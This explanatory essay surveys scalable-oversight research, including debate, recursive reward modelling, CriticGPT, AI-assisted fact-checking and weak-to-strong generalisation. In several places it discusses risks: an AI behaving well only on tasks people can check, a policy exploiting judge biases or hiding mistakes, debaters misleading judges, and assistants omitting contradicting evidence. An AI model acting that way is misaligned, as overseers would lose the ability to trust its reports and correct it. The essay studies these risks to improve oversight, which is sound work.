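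In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite verdicts and can attack each other's claims. A person reads both sides and decides which is right. If the dispute comes down to one step of a proof, she only has to check that step. The method relies on false arguments being easier to attack than to defend.

Recursive reward modelling uses assistants to train better assistants. In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023), Leike described it as a series of levels. At level one, people judge tasks they can assess reliably on their own, such as whether a reported bug is real. Training on these judgements produces an assistant that finds bugs. At level two, people use this assistant to judge whole programs, and those judgements train a more capable assistant for level three. If proving that a bug exists takes a complicated test, another assistant can look for mistakes in the test. Leike wants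 AI systems to do all the thinking involved in evaluation, so that people only have to say what they prefer.

This works only if judging with help stays easier than doing the task. Knowing when to trust the assistant also gets harder, because at higher levels the assistant does work that nobody can check directly. Leike worries that a system could learn to recognise which tasks people can check, and behave well only on those.

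### A critic for code

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tested how well CriticGPT could critique code written by ChatGPT. CriticGPT was a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained with RLHF. To get reliable training data, the researchers paid contractors to put subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and record what they had changed. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code. Because they already knew about at least one real bug, they could easily tell whether a critique had found it.

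The human reviewers came from the group that labelled data for ChatGPT and had a median of five years' experience with Python. They typically spent about 50 minutes on a critique. On code containing ChatGPT's mistakes, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the human ones 63% of the time. CriticGPT also caught more of the inserted bugs than people did, but it reported more bugs that didn't exist.

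Reviewers who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more complete critiques than reviewers working alone. The assisted reviewers caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did by itself but reported fewer imaginary ones, so human judgement mainly helped by removing false alarms.

The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that one person had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second person read the answer and the critique, and in 24% of these cases found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without critiques, a second person gave a similarly low rating only 6% of the time. The comparison exaggerates the benefit of reading a critique, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged.

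McAleese and colleagues didn't train a policy on the assisted judgements. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better policy, but warned that critics could introduce consistent biases. A policy could learn to exploit such a bias even if reviewers made fewer mistakes overall.

### How to tell whether the help works

To measure whether assistance helps a judge, researchers need tasks that are hard for the judge but have known answers. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) proposes tasks that specialists can do but unaided non-specialists and current AI systems cannot. In its first experiment, people answered exam questions and timed reading questions with help from an unreliable chatbot. They did substantially better than the chatbot alone and better than they did without it.

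Leike recommends a method that doesn't need specialists to solve the task. Researchers add a flaw to a real answer, show people either the original or the flawed version, with or without an assistant, and measure how often people find the flaw. The assistant may detect signs of tampering rather than the flaw itself, which would make the results look better than they would on natural mistakes.

### Checking 1,918 sentences

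The most detailed recent human study is *Human-AI Complementarity*, by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025). They tested how accurately people and AI could judge whether sentences written by the chatbot Gemini were true. Trained fact-checkers had already labelled all 1,918 sentences, with three people judging each one.

The AI fact-checker searched the web, picked out quotations and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict. They measured its confidence by the share of valid runs that gave this verdict. When that share was 62% or less, they used the majority verdict of several people instead. This left 280 sentences, 15% of the total, for people to judge.

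| Who judged the sentences | Error rate |
|---|---|
| One person | 24.9% |
| Majority of several people | 19.4% |
| AI fact-checker | 12.3% |
| AI, with people judging the 280 uncertain sentences | 10.7% |
| The same, with people also seeing the AI's evidence | 8.7% |

People improved the result even though they were much less accurate than the AI overall. On the 280 uncertain sentences, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of people without help was right 71.3% of the time.

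Without help, people judged about 25 sentences an hour in the first round, with an average of 5.5 judges per sentence. At that rate, judging every sentence takes about 420 hours. In a later round, people who saw the AI's evidence judged about 15 sentences an hour, so 5.5 judgements of each uncertain sentence take about 100 hours. The later round used only sentences that the AI found difficult, so the slower rate doesn't show that reading the evidence slowed people down. Most of the time saved came from having people judge fewer sentences. These figures leave out the time people spent writing the examples that trained the fact-checker.

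The study has two other weaknesses. The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they report results on. The people in the round with evidence could also have taken part in earlier rounds, so practice may explain some of their higher accuracy.

### When an assistant misleads the judge

The main objection to assisted judging is that a persuasive assistant can lead people to accept its mistakes. Jain and colleagues found evidence for this when they compared nine kinds of help on the uncertain sentences. People who saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 71% without help. But when the AI was wrong, they did significantly worse than people without help. Warnings that the AI could be mistaken didn't prevent this, and neither did a bonus that doubled people's pay if they were accurate enough.

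In one experiment in *Confirmation bias* (2025), people checked long answers written by GPT-4, and some also received GPT-4's guidance on how to research the claims in them. The paper concludes that it is difficult to give people meaningful help when they know that a system is usually but not always right.

Debate has similar weaknesses. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reports an experiment in which 297 people judged debates that researchers had manipulated to exploit a particular cognitive bias. The most confident judges were right less than half the time. People who said they knew the bias were just as likely to fall for it, and experience of judging debates didn't improve accuracy. Because the manipulation was deliberate, the experiment shows that debaters can mislead judges but not how often they would do so in practice. It also suggests that developers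 can't identify reliable judgements just by asking judges how confident they are.

Assistants can supply evidence and leave the conclusion to the person. In Jain and colleagues' study, people who saw only search results and selected quotations judged 73.3% of the uncertain sentences correctly, compared with 67.3% without help. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, the evidence raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, their accuracy was 64.0% with the evidence, no worse than the 61.5% without help. A program had confirmed that every quotation appeared in the search results. An assistant could still mislead people by leaving out a page that contradicts the others, and the omission would be harder to notice than a false quotation.

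Seeing arguments for both verdicts also kept people from relying too much on the AI, but it didn't make them more accurate. They were right 64.9% of the time, slightly less often than without help, though the difference could be due to chance. This was a weak test of debate, because there was only one round and the researchers hadn't trained the model to argue for both sides. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports a better result for human judges. If weaker models don't benefit as people do, a developer can't save human time by having a weaker model judge the debate.

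The right kind of help can also change as people gain experience. In a third round of Jain and colleagues' study, unaided individuals judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1% in the first. Seeing the evidence no longer made a significant difference on the uncertain sentences, and also seeing the AI's verdict and confidence made people less accurate. A developer would therefore have to keep testing whether an assistant still helps its users.

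### Learning from weak labels or easy tasks

The second way to save human time relies on generalisation, in which a model applies what it has learned to new cases. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor's labels and becomes more accurate than the supervisor. In easy-to-hard generalisation, a model learns from correct labels on easy tasks and applies the same standard to harder ones. A developer might train a judge on two-page proofs and use it on 200-page proofs.

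A student can outperform its supervisor if the supervisor's mistakes have no pattern. Suppose a supervisor labels proofs as correct or incorrect and gets a random 20% wrong. The best way to predict these labels is still to work out whether each proof is correct. But if the supervisor always accepts proofs that skip a difficult step with the word "clearly", the student can predict the labels better by learning to accept them too. Hurried evaluators make many predictable mistakes like this.

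Researchers measure weak-to-strong generalisation by the performance gap recovered:

(student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy).

The ceiling is the accuracy the strong model reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the supervisor's accuracy is 60%, the student's is 72% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered 12 of the 20 percentage points between the supervisor and the ceiling, or 60% of the gap. A result of zero means the student is no better than its supervisor. The measure is unreliable when the gap is small. With a supervisor at 78% and a ceiling of 80%, a one-point error in the student's accuracy changes the result by 50 percentage points.

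Both kinds of generalisation are plausible because larger models have already learned much of what makes a proof valid, which is also why they may need fewer labels. But two different rules can fit the same labels. If people always judge short proofs correctly, "accept valid proofs" and "accept proofs that a person would approve" accept the same short proofs. The rules differ only on proofs that people misjudge, so more labels on short proofs can't show which one the model has learned.

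### A judge trained on mathematics

Aggarwal and colleagues' method is a practical test of part of this idea. It trains a language model to judge responses, then uses that model to train a policy. *RLLM*, by Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues, describes the experiments in detail. The policy, a small model called Qwen3-1.7B, wrote 16 solutions to each of a set of mathematics problems. A much larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, labelled the solutions as correct or incorrect. The researchers then used 18,774 examples to train the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-32B to reason about a solution and predict its label.

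This judge supplied the reward while the policy practised on 3,000 new problems without seeing the answers. Every problem had a right answer, and the problems were hard to verify only because a simple program couldn't reliably compare answers. For example, two equations can look different and mean the same thing. The table shows the policy's average score on five mathematics competitions.

| Source of the reward | Average score |
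|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 35.2% |
| Best ordinary reward model | 36.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, untrained as a judge | 38.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, untrained as a judge | 41.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained as a judge | 41.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained as a judge | 43.4% |

Most of the improvement came from using a large model that reasons before giving a verdict. Training that model as a judge added only 1.5 points, and this gain is uncertain because such competitions have only about 30 problems each. With access to the right answers, a rule-based verifier raised the policy's score only to 35.7%, while a trained judge that compared solutions with the answers raised it to 43.2%. The policy trained without answers also improved on physics problems, from 15.6% to 18.8%, although its training covered only mathematics.

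Training the judge helped only when it was much more capable than the policy. Training raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy as a judge from 70% to 81%, but Qwen3-1.7B stayed at about 57%, and using its trained version as the judge didn't improve the policy further. Training Qwen3-32B on other models' solutions made it better at judging those solutions, but the improvement didn't carry over to training the policy.

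The judge was about 19 times the size of the policy, and a still larger model had labelled the judge's training data, so the experiment doesn't test whether a weak judge can supervise a stronger policy. The developer of the world's most capable model has no stronger model to act as judge or label data.

It also doesn't show that a judge trained on mathematics can assess open-ended work. For general requests, Whitehouse and colleagues used an untrained copy of Qwen3-1.7B to compare the policy's responses in pairs. On hard prompts, the resulting policy won 8.5% of comparisons, while the best policy trained with an ordinary reward model won 6.0%. On creative writing, it won 14.7%, while the best alternative won 15.8%. GPT-4.1 judged both tests. These results do come from training a policy, but the judge had no training on checkable tasks.

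### Reward models trained on web pages

In *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained reward models without any labels from people or other models. They split passages of mathematical web text in two and used the first part of each as a prompt. The preferred response was the passage's real second part, and the rejected responses were the second parts of other passages in the same batch. A batch of 32 passages gives 32 × 31 = 992 comparisons, which they used to train the reward model with the standard Bradley–Terry loss.

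Their best set-up raised average accuracy on RewardBench 2 by up to 7.7 percentage points over the untrained reward model, using only 11 million tokens of text. The gain was 16.1 points on mathematics and 5.4 on safety. These are the largest gains at any point in training, so they somewhat overstate the improvement.

The rejected responses had to be hard to tell from the real one. When the researchers cut passages only between sentences, the average gain was 0.8 points. They think the gain was small because this discarded many neighbouring passages, so the remaining continuations were about unrelated subjects and easy to reject. Cutting mid-sentence kept more passages from the same page together, so the model had to learn finer differences.

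Better benchmark accuracy led to only a small improvement in the policies. Fan and colleagues used GRPO to train two policies on competition mathematics, one with the web-text reward model and one with the same model before its training.

| Reward used in training | 3-billion-parameter policy | 8-billion-parameter policy |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 26.8% | 42.3% |
| Reward model before web-text training | 39.9% | 42.8% |
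| Reward model after web-text training | 42.0% | 43.7% |
| Best reward model trained on curated preferences | 43.9% | 46.5% |

The smaller policy gained 15.2 points with the web-text reward model and 13.1 with the untrained version, so the web text accounts for only about two points. The researchers trained policies only on mathematics. For safety and instruction-following, they tested the reward model on benchmarks and had it choose among finished responses, so there is no evidence yet that it is safe to optimise a policy against it on those tasks.

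It makes sense that this training helps, since a reward model has to follow an argument to identify its continuation. But if a web page contains a false proof, the reward model learns to score the proof's next false step above a true statement from another page. Fan and colleagues see their method as a way to make human feedback less costly, not to replace it.

### Why some examples still need human certification

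Almost every success described here depends on answers that the researchers could trust. To calculate the performance gap recovered, they need a ceiling, which requires correct labels for the hard task. If a developer had enough of those labels to train on, it wouldn't need the weak supervisor. Without such labels, a rising reward could mean that the policy is improving or that it is exploiting the judge's mistakes.

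Testing a judge takes far fewer certified examples than training one. If a judge is right about 90% of the time, 400 examples are enough to measure its accuracy with a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. One expert could certify them in about 730 hours, at GDPval's average of 109 minutes each. The examples should include recent responses from the policy, since older ones go out of date as it trains.

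Adding known flaws to good responses can reduce this work, because whoever adds a flaw already knows where it is. But McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that the bugs their contractors inserted were quite different from the mistakes models make naturally. A judge could find every inserted flaw and still miss the ones a policy has learned to hide. Jain and colleagues also expect trustworthy labels to become harder to collect as AI improves, and they point out that there may already be no good way to get them for some questions, such as moral ones.
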